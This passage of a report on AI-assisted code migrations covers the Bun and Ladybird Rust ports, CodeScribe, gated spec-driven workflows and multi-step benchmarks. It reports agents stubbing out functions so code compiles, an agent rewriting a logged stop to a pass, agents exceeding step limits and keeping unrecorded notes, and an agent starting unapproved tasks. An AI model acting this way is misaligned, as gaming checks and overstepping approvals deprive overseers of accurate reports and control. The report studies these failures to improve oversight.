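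Kling found no regressions in 52,898 test262 tests or 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, and no slowdown in his JavaScript benchmarks. He also browsed the web in a lockstep mode that ran both versions on every script and compared their output.

The comparison limits how good the new code can be. A different but equally sensible choice of register (a numbered slot for a temporary value) would change the bytecode, so the Rust code copies the C++ code's choices. Kling acknowledges that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write code this way, and plans to simplify it once the project can retire the C++ version. Until then, developers have to add any new JavaScript feature to both versions in the same way, or the comparison will fail. The method also preserves any bugs in the C++ version.

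Keeping both versions makes it easy to go back. Ladybird's February newsletter (Ladybird, 2026) reported that the Rust version was now the default, but that one setting would restore the C++ version and another would run both in lockstep. A missed error would also have had limited consequences because Ladybird had not yet had its first alpha release, which *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Willison, 2026) lists in November.

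### A guide, a table and three trial files

Bun was a much larger job, and far more people depended on the result. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, counts 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and over 22 million downloads a month. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no time for fixes or new features. He ported everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the two languages. Like Kling, he wanted the Rust code to follow the original closely, so that anyone who understood the original could read it.

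Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to agents. In a typical workflow, one agent did the task, two others reviewed the work, and a fourth applied their corrections. The stages left different records for the next agents to start from.

| Stage | What exposed mistakes | Where the next agents started |
|---|---|---|
| Porting guide | Model reviewers and Sumner | The written guide |
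| Lifetime table | Model reviewers and Sumner | The finished table |
| Trial on 3 files | Model reviewers | The guide and the table |
| Translation of 1,448 files | Model reviewers | The files committed so far |
| Compilation | Compiler | A list of errors for each part of the program |
| First runs | Crashes | Crash reports, grouped by command |
| Test suite | Failing tests | A list of failures for each test file |

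Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes it as a 600-line file. One rule banned Rust's standard functions for files and networks, because Bun manages those itself. Another required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to satisfy Rust's memory rules, to avoid confusing anyone who later compared it with the Zig version.

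The lifetime table recorded information missing from the Zig code. Rust requires a program to establish how long data must stay in memory if other code refers to it, whereas in Zig often only the programmer knows this. Agents read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for the difficult ones. Two reviewers checked each proposal. Another round of review checked for conflicts between the table and the guide, and Sumner read both himself. This was probably his most valuable reading, because a wrong entry could spread to every file that used the field.

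The trial covered three of the 1,448 files. The two reviewers checked that each file's Rust code behaved like the Zig code and followed both documents. This took little work and could reveal serious faults in the instructions, but three files can't represent a whole codebase. If a troublesome pattern occurs in 5% of files, a random sample of three has only a 14% chance of including it. The trial also didn't show what would happen when many agents worked in the same folder.

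### Sixty-four agents in one repository

That problem appeared about two minutes into the full run. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes in a folder, including other agents' changes. A second agent restored stashed changes, and a third ran a command that discards uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude change the workflow's instructions to forbid these commands and slow ones such as compiling, and the agents resumed. When this proved too slow, he divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each.

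The translation then went quickly. The commit chart in Sumner's post shows about 760,000 new lines between 7 am and 4 pm on 4 May. No compiler had checked any of them, and "absolutely none of it worked yet".

Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, to make compilation faster. Rust doesn't allow crates to depend on each other in a circle, but many of Bun's did. He had tried to prepare the Zig code for this before the port, but hadn't gone far enough. Instead of starting over, he used one workflow to determine and record where each piece of code belonged, and another to move it.

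Once the circular dependencies were gone, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow saved them in lists and gave each group of agents one crate at a time. The compiler ran only at the start of each round, so that agents wouldn't get in each other's way. Each run rebuilt the list from the code, as Google's nightly search did, so the list couldn't stay out of date for long. Orosz reports that the agents fixed the errors between midnight and 11:30 am, while Sumner and the team got some sleep.

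### Functions that compiled but did nothing

Sumner had asked the agents to get all the crates to compile. Some of them did this by replacing the functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and type but don't do the work. For example, a function that should look up the size of a file might become:

```
fn file_size(path: &str) -> u64 { 0 }
```

This compiles because zero is a valid size. The agents had followed the instruction as written, but a stub delays detection of the error. The compiler would have reported the original fault immediately, while a stub goes unnoticed until a test calls the function, if one exists.

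The agents had also begun to write long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule instead of repairing these places by hand. They were to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that the problems stopped within a few hours.

He followed the same policy throughout the port. When he found a mistake, he changed the instruction or loop that had allowed it instead of the code. With 64 agents at work, correcting one function by hand would not have stopped the other agents from making the same mistake. Airbnb's engineers had similarly read a few failed files and corrected the prompt.

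The weakness of this policy is that a better instruction doesn't repair existing code. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, which grows in blocks. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig version but only 64 in the port, where a comment marked the number as a stand-in until a later phase. The placeholder wasn't replaced until after the merge. It cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit. Searching the code for words such as "stand-in" and "placeholder" before merging would probably have found it.

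Better instructions weren't enough for some problems. Some of Bun's tests use up every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner found that these tests needed stronger isolation, and had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power they could use. The machine still crashed several times.

### A second model as reviewer

Each reviewer was another copy of Claude with its own context, the text that a model can see while it works. It saw the proposed change but not the first agent's reasoning, so it had to judge the code itself. It was told to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. Sumner compares this with human review, where an author who wants to finish may be too ready to accept the work.

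In one example, Bun calls a C library to close a connection to another process. The library still needs the connection's memory a moment later, when it finishes closing. But in the translated code, Rust automatically freed that memory as soon as the current block ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do later. The reviewer explained the fault, and the correction left the memory for the library's closing routine to free.

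Sumner describes this as one of many bugs that the reviewers caught, but he doesn't report how many they missed or how often they flagged correct code. His reviewers came from the same model family as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have overlooked some of the same mistakes. Kling used different models, which should reduce that risk, but he doesn't report figures either.

One mistake that got through is easy to miss even with both versions side by side. In simplified form, the code was:

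```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. Zig always runs the call inside the brackets. Rust removes the `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the versions that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file in those builds. Sumner attributes most of the port's regressions to code like this, which looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Staying close to the original made the port easier to review but made this kind of mistake harder to see. Listing these differences in the porting guide, with a search for each, would help in the next port.

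### From the first start to the merge

Once everything compiled, the first test was to have Bun print its version number, but it crashed on startup. After the agents fixed that, a workflow went through Bun's commands one by one and gave each group of crashes to an agent. The agents then ran about 100 test files at a time and repaired the failures.

When the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 still failed, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. On 9 May, when 99.8% of the tests passed, Sumner still saw a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Discarding the port was still an option because the old version was still in use.

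Sumner merged it five days later, after every test had passed on all platforms. Before merging, he tried a number of commands by hand and checked that the tests were running rather than being skipped, which was a sensible precaution after the stubs. The pull request added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take more than 11 days, about as long as the whole port. Instead of reading every line, Sumner checked that the model reviewers were catching discrepancies and enforcing the two documents, and read a lot of the code himself next to the Zig version. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

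Sumner was confident enough to merge the port and commit the project to Rust, but not yet to release it to users. Anthropic's Claude Code began to use the Rust version on 17 June. In *9 posts tagged "bun"*, Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of the program. The first stable release came on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred Sumner and colleagues, 2026) lists the rewrite among many other changes. The port took 11 days to reach the main code and another 14 weeks to reach a stable release.

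### Faults found after the merge

By July, the Bun team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Sumner describes four in detail, and the test suite seems to have missed each one for a different reason.

| Regression | Likely reason the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| The development server stopped updating some pages | It happened only in release builds |
| Reading certain text crashed Bun | The text needed an unusual encoding marker and an odd number of bytes |
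| Large projects ran out of room for filenames | It took more than 270,000 names |
| A package name appeared as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | It affected only the display of an interactive command |

Some of the work after the merge was on security. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs*, a changelog for the week of the merge, reports fixes for 36 reachable security issues. It is unclear how many came from the port and how many were already in the Zig code. By July, Bun had also been through 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, an Anthropic product. The team now feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers continuously. When an input exposes a bug, Claude writes a fix and a person reviews it. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 pull requests.

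About 27,000 of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were still inside `unsafe` blocks in July. Most blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library. Bun will always need some of these, because it relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++. A count of `unsafe` lines can understate the risk. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a function that Bun presented as safe but that could return a reference to memory the program had freed. The proposed fix labelled the function `unsafe`, which warns programmers who call it but doesn't make it safe.

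Bun now runs a growing part of its code under Miri, a tool that detects such errors while a program executes. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can find errors only in the runs it checks and can't prove that the code is safe in general.

Some evidence also comes from an outside user, Prisma, which hosts applications and pauses idle ones. Bun's old version didn't detect that its database connections had died during a pause, so new queries waited forever. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this and a set of memory leaks "perfectly". That is good evidence about those faults, but not about the rest of the program.

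### Objections from the Zig community

The best-known criticism comes from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch errors in a million new lines when it had missed the bugs in the Zig code.

Part of the answer is that the suite caught many errors, with 972 test files failing on the first full run. It checks thousands of behaviours, and a faulty translation will break many of them. Bun's old memory bugs often depended on rare timing or unusual inputs, which tests easily miss in any language. Kelley is right that the suite would miss new bugs of that kind too. Sumner relies on Rust's compiler to catch those, so his argument is strongest for ordinary Rust code and weakest where Bun calls C and C++ libraries.

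Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed. Sumner says two model reviewers examined every line, so Kelley is right only in the sense that much of the code had no human reviewer. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, pointed out that before AI, the person who wrote the code had at least read it while writing it.

Another commenter in the same discussion found that the port had added a short pause to a test. Someone replied that the pause fitted the test's description, which was about reading output after a few milliseconds. Both may be right. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out edits that make a test easier to pass, so a person should look at every changed test in a port like this. There are far fewer changed tests than lines of new code.

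Kelley's other main point is that projects eliminate bugs by spending engineering time on them, whatever the language. He adds that Zig supported some of the optimisations that made Bun faster, and that much of the work to shrink the program was unrelated to Rust. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) supports the port but partly agrees with Kelley. It concludes that stricter rules in Zig might also have solved some of the problems, and that nobody knows which approach would have cost less. Its author asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol to judge the technical question, so it isn't fully independent of Anthropic either.

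A contributor to *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on the Zig forum Ziggit, objects that the price of Bun's port leaves out the cost of cleaning up the code. The contributor argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced code written the way Rust programmers write it, whereas Bun has a close copy of its Zig code. This is a fair correction to the $165,000 figure, which also omits Sumner's time and everything after the merge. However, Sumner always intended to do the clean-up later, and users can benefit from the Rust version in the meantime.

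### What each project's tests could establish

Ladybird's comparison took its expected results from the old program, so it could check any script that Kling loaded. Bun's tests used expected results that people had written. There were 60,624 of these tests on Linux, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so nobody had to translate them when Bun moved from Zig to Rust.

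Bun's tests could therefore confirm only the behaviour that somebody had thought to check, so the new version could still differ from the old one elsewhere, as the odd-length text and the misspelled package name show. Ladybird's comparison covers more behaviour for each script because it includes the whole output, even details that nobody would write a test for. But it covers only the scripts that somebody has run, and it wouldn't reveal a memory error that left the output unchanged.

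Ladybird's method wouldn't work for all of Bun. A web server's behaviour depends on timing and on other machines, so two correct versions can produce different results. But much of Bun turns one text into another. It converts TypeScript to JavaScript, combines many source files into one, and reads formats such as JSON and YAML. The team could run the last Zig version and the Rust version on thousands of public packages and compare the results, using release builds so that mistakes like the vanished `debug_assert!` line could appear. Sumner doesn't report doing this.

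A person would still have to sort the mismatches. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version still had, so some mismatches would be improvements. Kling avoided this problem by requiring identical output first and leaving improvements until later.

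## Approving the specification and plan before the code

Sumner read Bun's porting guide before any agent translated a file. Some teams make that kind of reading a formal checkpoint, where a person must approve a specification and a plan before anyone writes code. The specification states what the finished code must do, and the plan lists the steps.

### CodeScribe's four commands

Akash Dhruv and Anshu Dubey moved towards this approach over several papers on scientific software. They began with MCFM, a program that simulates particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. It consisted of 450 to 500 short files in Fortran, and physicists wanted it in C++ so that it would work with newer libraries. Dhruv and Dubey (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code Translation and Software Development*, describe CodeScribe, the tool they built for this in 2024. It has four commands:

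1. Index lists the functions, subroutines and modules in every file. Without this list, models often made up code for functions that already existed elsewhere.
2. Inspect lets a developer ask a model questions about chosen files, with the index as background.
3. Draft applies fixed rules to produce rough C++ with the right variable types, and adds comments about functions defined in other files.
4. Translate sends the model the Fortran file, the draft and a template. The model returns a C++ file and an interface.

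The interface lets old and new code run together, so developers can test each file as they convert it. If one Fortran file calls a subroutine in another, and only the second file has been converted to C++, the interface passes the call to the C++ version.

Experts wrote the template by hand, with conversion rules and a worked example for a group of similar files. After each translation they reviewed, compiled and tested the code, then either fixed the errors by hand or changed the template and ran the model again. They also wrote special array classes, because array positions start at 1 in Fortran and at 0 in C++.

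A person decides on the template early, but the models didn't always follow it. One MCFM file defines a function called `zab2` in a single line that looks like an assignment to an array. The template explained how to convert such functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned `zab2` into an array anyway, while GPT-4o wrote a function but used it as if it were a number. A developer needed about two and a half minutes to review GPT-4o's file and about as long to test it. These models are old, and this test covered only one file. Dhruv and Dubey report that the tool raised their output from two or three files a day to between 10 and 12.

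### Asking the model what it has understood

A useful early check came from a later project that added a new method to Flash-X, a physics simulator, rather than translating code. Dubey and Dhruv (2025), in *Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance*, found that once a model had written faulty code, explaining the fault was so difficult that they usually started a new chat. They had more success when they first asked the model to explain the task without writing any code.

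Flash-X divides space into blocks. A particle near the edge of a block also affects the neighbouring block, so the new method makes a temporary copy of the particle for each neighbour it affects. If the particle is near an edge along k axes, it needs 2^k − 1 copies. That gives at most three copies in two dimensions (one to the side, one above or below, and one diagonally) and seven in three dimensions.

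ChatGPT's explanation gave maximums of 8 and 27, because it allowed for blocks so thin that a particle could be near two opposite edges at once. Dubey and Dhruv corrected this in a couple of sentences, and the model revised its explanation. The mistake would have been harder to spot in finished code, where it might have appeared only as an oversized array and some extra branches. Two weaker models couldn't produce a usable explanation, so the researchers split the task into two simpler ones for them.

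### Specifications that agents may not edit

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) returned to MCFM with agents in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, starting from a version with 445 candidate Fortran files. People write the specification and the plan, and only people may record an approval. The agents may read these files but write only to their own log, where they note what they tried and what remains. Another agent or a colleague can therefore resume from the files on disk.

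The agents translate files in groups of about five. Each file goes through two checks. The first alters the new code's behaviour and confirms that a benchmark result changes, which shows that the benchmark uses the file. The second confirms that the unaltered file reproduces the Fortran result within a fixed tolerance. Before starting another group, an agent has to run a script that blocks the new group if three finished groups are waiting for approval, or if a waiting group contains a failed file.

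Dhruv and colleagues ran the task 14 times with three workflows. In the first, many Claude Code agents translated files in parallel and one agent combined the results. The other two used a loop in which an author agent did the work and a reviewer agent checked it. One loop ran in a new version of CodeScribe and the other in Claude Code.

| Workflow | Main model | Runs | Files translated per run | Model cost per file |
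|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel agents, Claude Code | Opus 5, with Sonnet 5 in two runs | 3 | 13–16 | $1.98–$2.91 |
| Loop, CodeScribe | Opus 5 | 3 | 12–15 | $0.95–$1.07 |
| Loop, CodeScribe | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4–10 | $1.01–$1.60 |
| Loop, CodeScribe | Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | $1.94–$2.09 |
| Loop, Claude Code | Opus 5 | 2 | 13–15 | $1.18–$1.88 |
| Loop, Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 |

The researchers conclude that the CodeScribe loop completed about as many files as the parallel agents, at about a third of the cost per file. In the fairest comparison, both runs used Claude Code and Opus 5 and finished the same 15 files, and the loop cost about 40% as much. The parallel agents cost more because each had to read the same background material before translating a short file.

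The totals are probably similar largely because of the approval rule. Three groups of about five files make about 15, which is where the best runs stopped. At that rate, the agents would have to wait for a person about 30 times to process all 445 files. Every run ended at or before the approval point, so the experiment measures the agents' work up to the approval and provides little information about the approvals themselves. Dhruv and colleagues don't report how long the experts spent on the specification or how often they refused a group, and the costs in the table exclude the experts' time.

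As with Bloomberg's agent Pomona, only the enforced limits held. CodeScribe's code capped the number of steps and protected files that agents weren't allowed to edit. In the Claude Code loop, these limits were only instructions, and one agent took 67 steps when the limit was 30. An approval file needs the same protection as those files, since an agent that can write to it could approve its own work.

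### A gap that every test missed

One MCFM file defines names for different levels of numerical precision, and more than 200 other files use it. The specification didn't explain how to translate these names, and the models chose two incompatible answers. For ordinary double precision, the choice looked like this:

```
Fortran:        dp = selected_real_kind(15)
C++, a type:    typedef double dp;
C++, a number:  const int dp = 8;
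```

Two of the three CodeScribe runs with Opus 5 defined `dp` as a type. The third, and all three with GPT-5.6 Sol, defined it as a number. Both versions passed every test because the other translated files used `double` directly instead of `dp`. If a later file declared a variable of type `dp`, it would compile only if `dp` had been defined as a type.

The people who wrote the specification had missed this question, and a second approval wouldn't have helped unless somebody thought to ask it. The first Claude Code run flagged the file for human review, but it also saved a note to itself outside the shared project files, and later runs that read the note skipped the file. Dhruv and colleagues admit that the note influenced three later runs without appearing in those runs' records. The decision to skip the file was reasonable, but nobody had approved it. A person who approves a specification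 should therefore know what else the agent will read.

### Six stages and an audit trail

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied records from seven of their own projects that used a stricter process. The work goes through six stages: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. A person must approve each stage before the next one starts.

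A reviewer agent first checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. For specifications, one defect is a subjective acceptance criterion, such as "the solver should be fast" instead of "the solver finishes the sample case within a minute". The main agent is supposed to fix the blocking defects (the most serious kind) and pass the others on to the person.

During execution, the main agent gives each task to a new agent, with a list of the files that agent may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the names, sizes and modification times of the project's files with those at the start of the round. The work should stop if any file has changed that was not on a completed task's list.

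Abdo and Brom don't count how often they changed or rejected something at each approval, which would be the most useful figure for understanding the human checkpoints. The closest figures they give are from the archiving stage, where the agent proposes lessons for future work. They approved three lessons and refused five in one project, and approved the whole list at once in another. They do report what the reviewer agent found in the four projects for which its reports survive.

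| Stage | Documents reviewed | Blocking defect in the first review | Blocking defects in all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Specification | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| Plan | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Task list | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Execution | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Archiving | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The most common blocking defects were technical claims without evidence, subjective criteria, and task checks that nobody could run as written. A person can easily fix all of these before coding begins. But Abdo and Brom didn't verify that the findings were real defects, and the reviewer listed at least one problem in 106 of its 111 reports. The reviewer was also less independent than they had intended, since the main agent added its own comments to 39 of the 81 recorded review requests.

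### What got past the approvals

The comparison of files flagged 11 of 247 checks. Six of these came from a cloud-storage program that had altered files in the background, and three from changes the main agent had made outside any task, mostly at the authors' request. One came from a command that rebuilt some files, and only one from an agent that exceeded its task. The main agent stopped the work for four of the 11. In one other case, it logged a stop and then ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived.

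The most serious failure happened in a project to revise a technical book. The main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a chapter, and the authors gave an unclear reply about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, and the authors later had to order the figures restored. A simple program that locked the task list after approval would have prevented this.

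The same project shows that a defect can remain uncorrected even after an agent reports it. In four tasks, an agent noted that the text never mentioned two of the figures. The main agent copied these notes into the log, but nobody acted on them until the authors read the chapter.

The file comparison can also miss unauthorized changes. If the first task may change `solver.f90` and the fifth changes it without permission in the same round, the check still passes because the first task had permission. The check covers only one folder. Abdo and Brom can't recompute the individual checks, because the main agent wrote the results itself and saved a full list of files only for each round.

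The logs don't record how carefully anyone read the documents. They also can't show what the approvals prevented, because every project had them. Five of the nine pieces of work were books, a research dossier or a research paper. The other four were software features, and none was a migration. The study is good evidence of how such a process can fail, but not of how often it would fail in a large code transformation.

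### How closely people read plans

Atlassian, which makes project management software, counted approvals in a 2024 trial of its coding agent, HULA. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) reports that engineers approved 433 of 527 plans, or 82%. HULA generated code for 376 of the approved plans, but only 95 led to a pull request, and engineers merged 56. About 13% of the approved plans therefore ended in merged code. The models of 2024 may have written poor code from good plans, or engineers may have approved plans too easily. The figures don't show which, but they do show that a high approval rate is a poor guide to the finished work.

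Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who give agents written specifications. Most of those who didn't build specification tools themselves read the specifications only in part or had another agent review them. Those who read them in full usually worked in organisations where several people reviewed each specification together. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three, and a person who reads the specification carefully may be the only one able to notice it.

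The design of a plan can help developers review it. The tool in *Waypoint* marks each of the agent's assumptions and lets a developer comment on it directly. In a trial, 16 developers each reviewed one plan with this tool and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, they made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 without it, and 15 corrections to the required behaviour, compared with 7. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with the tool and 8 without it. The developers felt more ready to let the agent proceed after using the tool, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer made no requests or comments.

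Some mistakes can't be found by reading the plan, however carefully. One engineer interviewed for *Waypoint* described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow, a restriction recorded only deep in another team's wiki. The tool attaches to every plan a list of the sources the agent consulted, which could at least prompt a reviewer to ask what was missing.

### When the code departs from the plan

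In *Waypoint*, agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without further help. The study traced 51 specific requests that developers had added to the plans and found that the agents followed 42 of them. They followed 31 of 33 requests in plans made with the new tool, and 11 of 18 in plans made with ordinary plan modes. The requests differed between the two groups, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

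One of the missed requests concerned a code transformation. A developer wanted to hide deleted bookmarks without editing 83 places in the code one by one, so the approved plan put the logic in one shared module. The agent created the module but used it in only one place, and added separate filters across 34 files. The result still passed all the tests for the required behaviour, as did the other 31 implementations.

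*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which the specification needed many corrections after it was first written. Abenhaïm wanted AI requests in his program to continue after a user closed the window. An agent wrote the specification, then compared it with the existing code 14 times and made about 85 corrections. The number of files it expected to change rose from 110 to 160. When the agent found nothing to correct in the last comparison, Abenhaïm froze the specification and let the agent write the code.

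The agent then compared the new code with the specification 17 times and made another 116 corrections. The final change touched 189 files. Abenhaïm had only skimmed the specification and read none of the code, but he found no bugs in about 30 sessions of use. He sells the agent, and one person could easily miss a rare timing error in 30 sessions. Still, because the specification was frozen, each new check compared the code with the same requirements.

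A reviewer can use an approved plan in the same way. In the bookmark example, the developer had asked for one shared module and the agent had added filters to 34 files, so the list of changed files alone would have shown that something was wrong.

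## Reliability of early, middle and late steps

A person who approves a specification is checking the work near the start of a transformation, where one mistake can spread to every later step. Whether this is the best place for a human checkpoint depends on where models make mistakes. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure success at each step, and success usually falls at later steps. This drop can have several causes, which call for different responses.

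### Three reasons for a failure at a late step

Suppose a team replaces `datetime.utcnow()` throughout a login system, and the first failure appears at deployment. There are three possible explanations:

- Difficulty. The step is hard even when everything before it is right. For example, the team may have to convert millions of stored times while the service is running.
- Inherited errors. The step would have succeeded from correct code but started from faulty code. For example, the model may have left a time without a zone in a shared module, and then written the deployment script to match it.
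- Late detection. Nothing went wrong in the step itself, but an older mistake came to light there, as with the old sessions that broke the login system after its tests had passed.

A stronger model or an expert can help with a difficult step. A check between steps can catch errors before later steps inherit them. If mistakes are detected late, the process needs a better check closer to where they are made. In the Python migration that Corchero and colleagues describe, for example, a wrong choice of package at the start could go unnoticed until deployment, and assigning an expert to the deployment step would do little good.

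Work can also come late because it is hard. Airbnb's last 3% of files were last because the model had already failed on them many times, so they aren't evidence that coming late makes a file harder.

### Success along a chain of steps

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. Each step started from the code the agent had left at the end of the previous step. Thirteen tasks were migrations, such as moving a website in stages from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to version 8.1.

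The share of attempts that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth. Some fall is inevitable because an attempt that fails one step can never rejoin this group. The share of individual steps passed, a more informative measure, fell from 40.7% to 27.8%.

The result of the previous step mattered much more. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because most steps also retest earlier behaviour, so an old fault can make a new step fail even if the new work is perfect. A weak model on a hard task will also fail several steps in a row, whether or not earlier errors carry over.

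*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) partly solved both problems. Ten agents built 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages, and nobody told them when a stage had failed. Separate tests covered only the new behaviour in each stage. Agents passed these tests 70.2% of the time (coincidentally the same figure as above) if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% if they had failed it. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task gave 72.6% and 29.0%. That comparison holds the requested work constant but not the agents' ability, and stronger agents were more likely to have passed the previous stage.

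Wang and colleagues also found that runs with no earlier failures passed the second, third and later stages between 66.6% and 77.7% of the time, with no downward trend. This suggests that late stages aren't much less reliable when the earlier work is correct. However, runs that get that far without a failure come disproportionately from easy tasks and strong agents, which could hide a real increase in difficulty.

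*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on inherited errors. Five models attempted the same tasks both from the original code and from code that another agent had submitted as complete although it failed some hidden tests. On one set of programming tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when the models started from the faulty code. Yet there was often little left to fix, since the median faulty version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. In most failed attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

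The agents in that experiment didn't know that the earlier work had failed. A check between steps would probably help, even if it only reported that something was wrong. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, but they repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it.

None of these studies fully separates a step's position from its difficulty. To do that, researchers would have to start every step from correct code and place the same kind of step early in some tasks and late in others. Zeng and colleagues list the use of correct starting code as future work. Two other benchmarks compare isolated tasks with continuous work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 80% on isolated tasks, but at most 38.03% when agents build on their own earlier code. *EvoCode-Bench*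 (2026) concludes that success in single rounds can overstate reliability over a long session. These comparisons show that agents do worse when they continue from their own work, but they don't isolate the effect of a step's position, because later tasks in a project still differ from earlier ones.

Experiments with simpler tasks give some support to both explanations. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models received the plan and all the facts they needed for a long task, but their accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. This was partly because they made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes, although reasoning before each answer reduced this effect. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles and algorithms were concentrated on a few hard steps. Position may therefore have some effect of its own, but hard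 steps and inherited errors seem more important for planning a code transformation.

### Forty failures at step 2

A low success rate at one step can also come from the way somebody divided the task. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models write code to analyse 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The analysis had five steps:

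1. Combine 12 yearly files.
2. Mark each person who had held the same position before.
3. Count the appointments and reappointments by organisation and year.
4. Calculate how the reappointment rate varies with the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

In half of the runs, the model received all five steps in one prompt and wrote a single script. In the other half, it received a separate prompt for each step and wrote five scripts, which ran in order. Gemini Flash 3 completed all 40 of its single-prompt runs, but all 40 of its separate-prompt runs failed at step 2 because of a mistake with a file path.

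The same model did the same work successfully in a single script, so the analysis in step 2 wasn't too hard for it. Splitting the task added work, since each script had to find a file that an earlier one had saved. Steps 3 to 5 also count as incomplete, although they never ran. Cui and Alexander allowed no retries, and a single retry with the error message might well have fixed the path.

Among the runs that finished, the models agreed with a human analyst least often at steps 2 and 3. The instructions for these steps left some choices open, such as what to do with records that had no organisation. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between steps. At step 2, every row in a table of thousands had to match, while step 4 produced only a few rounded numbers and any image file passed step 5.

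Separate steps still make it possible to check and resume a migration partway through, but each handover needs its own check. Here, testing whether step 2 could open the file from step 1 would have taken seconds.

### Large changes left unfinished

When a change spans many files, an agent may complete the central edits and leave the rest undone. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactoring tasks from real projects in seven languages. The human-written solutions changed 11.5 source files on average, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks.

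Shi and colleagues compared how many files were changed by human programmers and by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The two distributions were similar up to about five files and differed above that. About 90% of the human changes touched 20 files or fewer, compared with 10 or fewer for the agents. The agents often edited the right central files but did not change call sites, configuration, documentation and test fixtures (the data and set-up that tests need).

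A call site that an agent forgets is usually easy to edit. The agent either never listed it or stopped before reaching it, so the problem may lie in the step that finds the places to change, even though it shows up at the end. Google addressed this by recording every known place in a sorted list before the model edited anything. Some agents may also have run out of budget, since each attempt was limited to 300 steps and $10, and failed attempts took more steps than successful ones.

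*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper fall with size. Four combinations of agent and model each translated 21 complete programs into another language, and hidden tests compared the behaviour of the old and new versions.

| Lines in the original program | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
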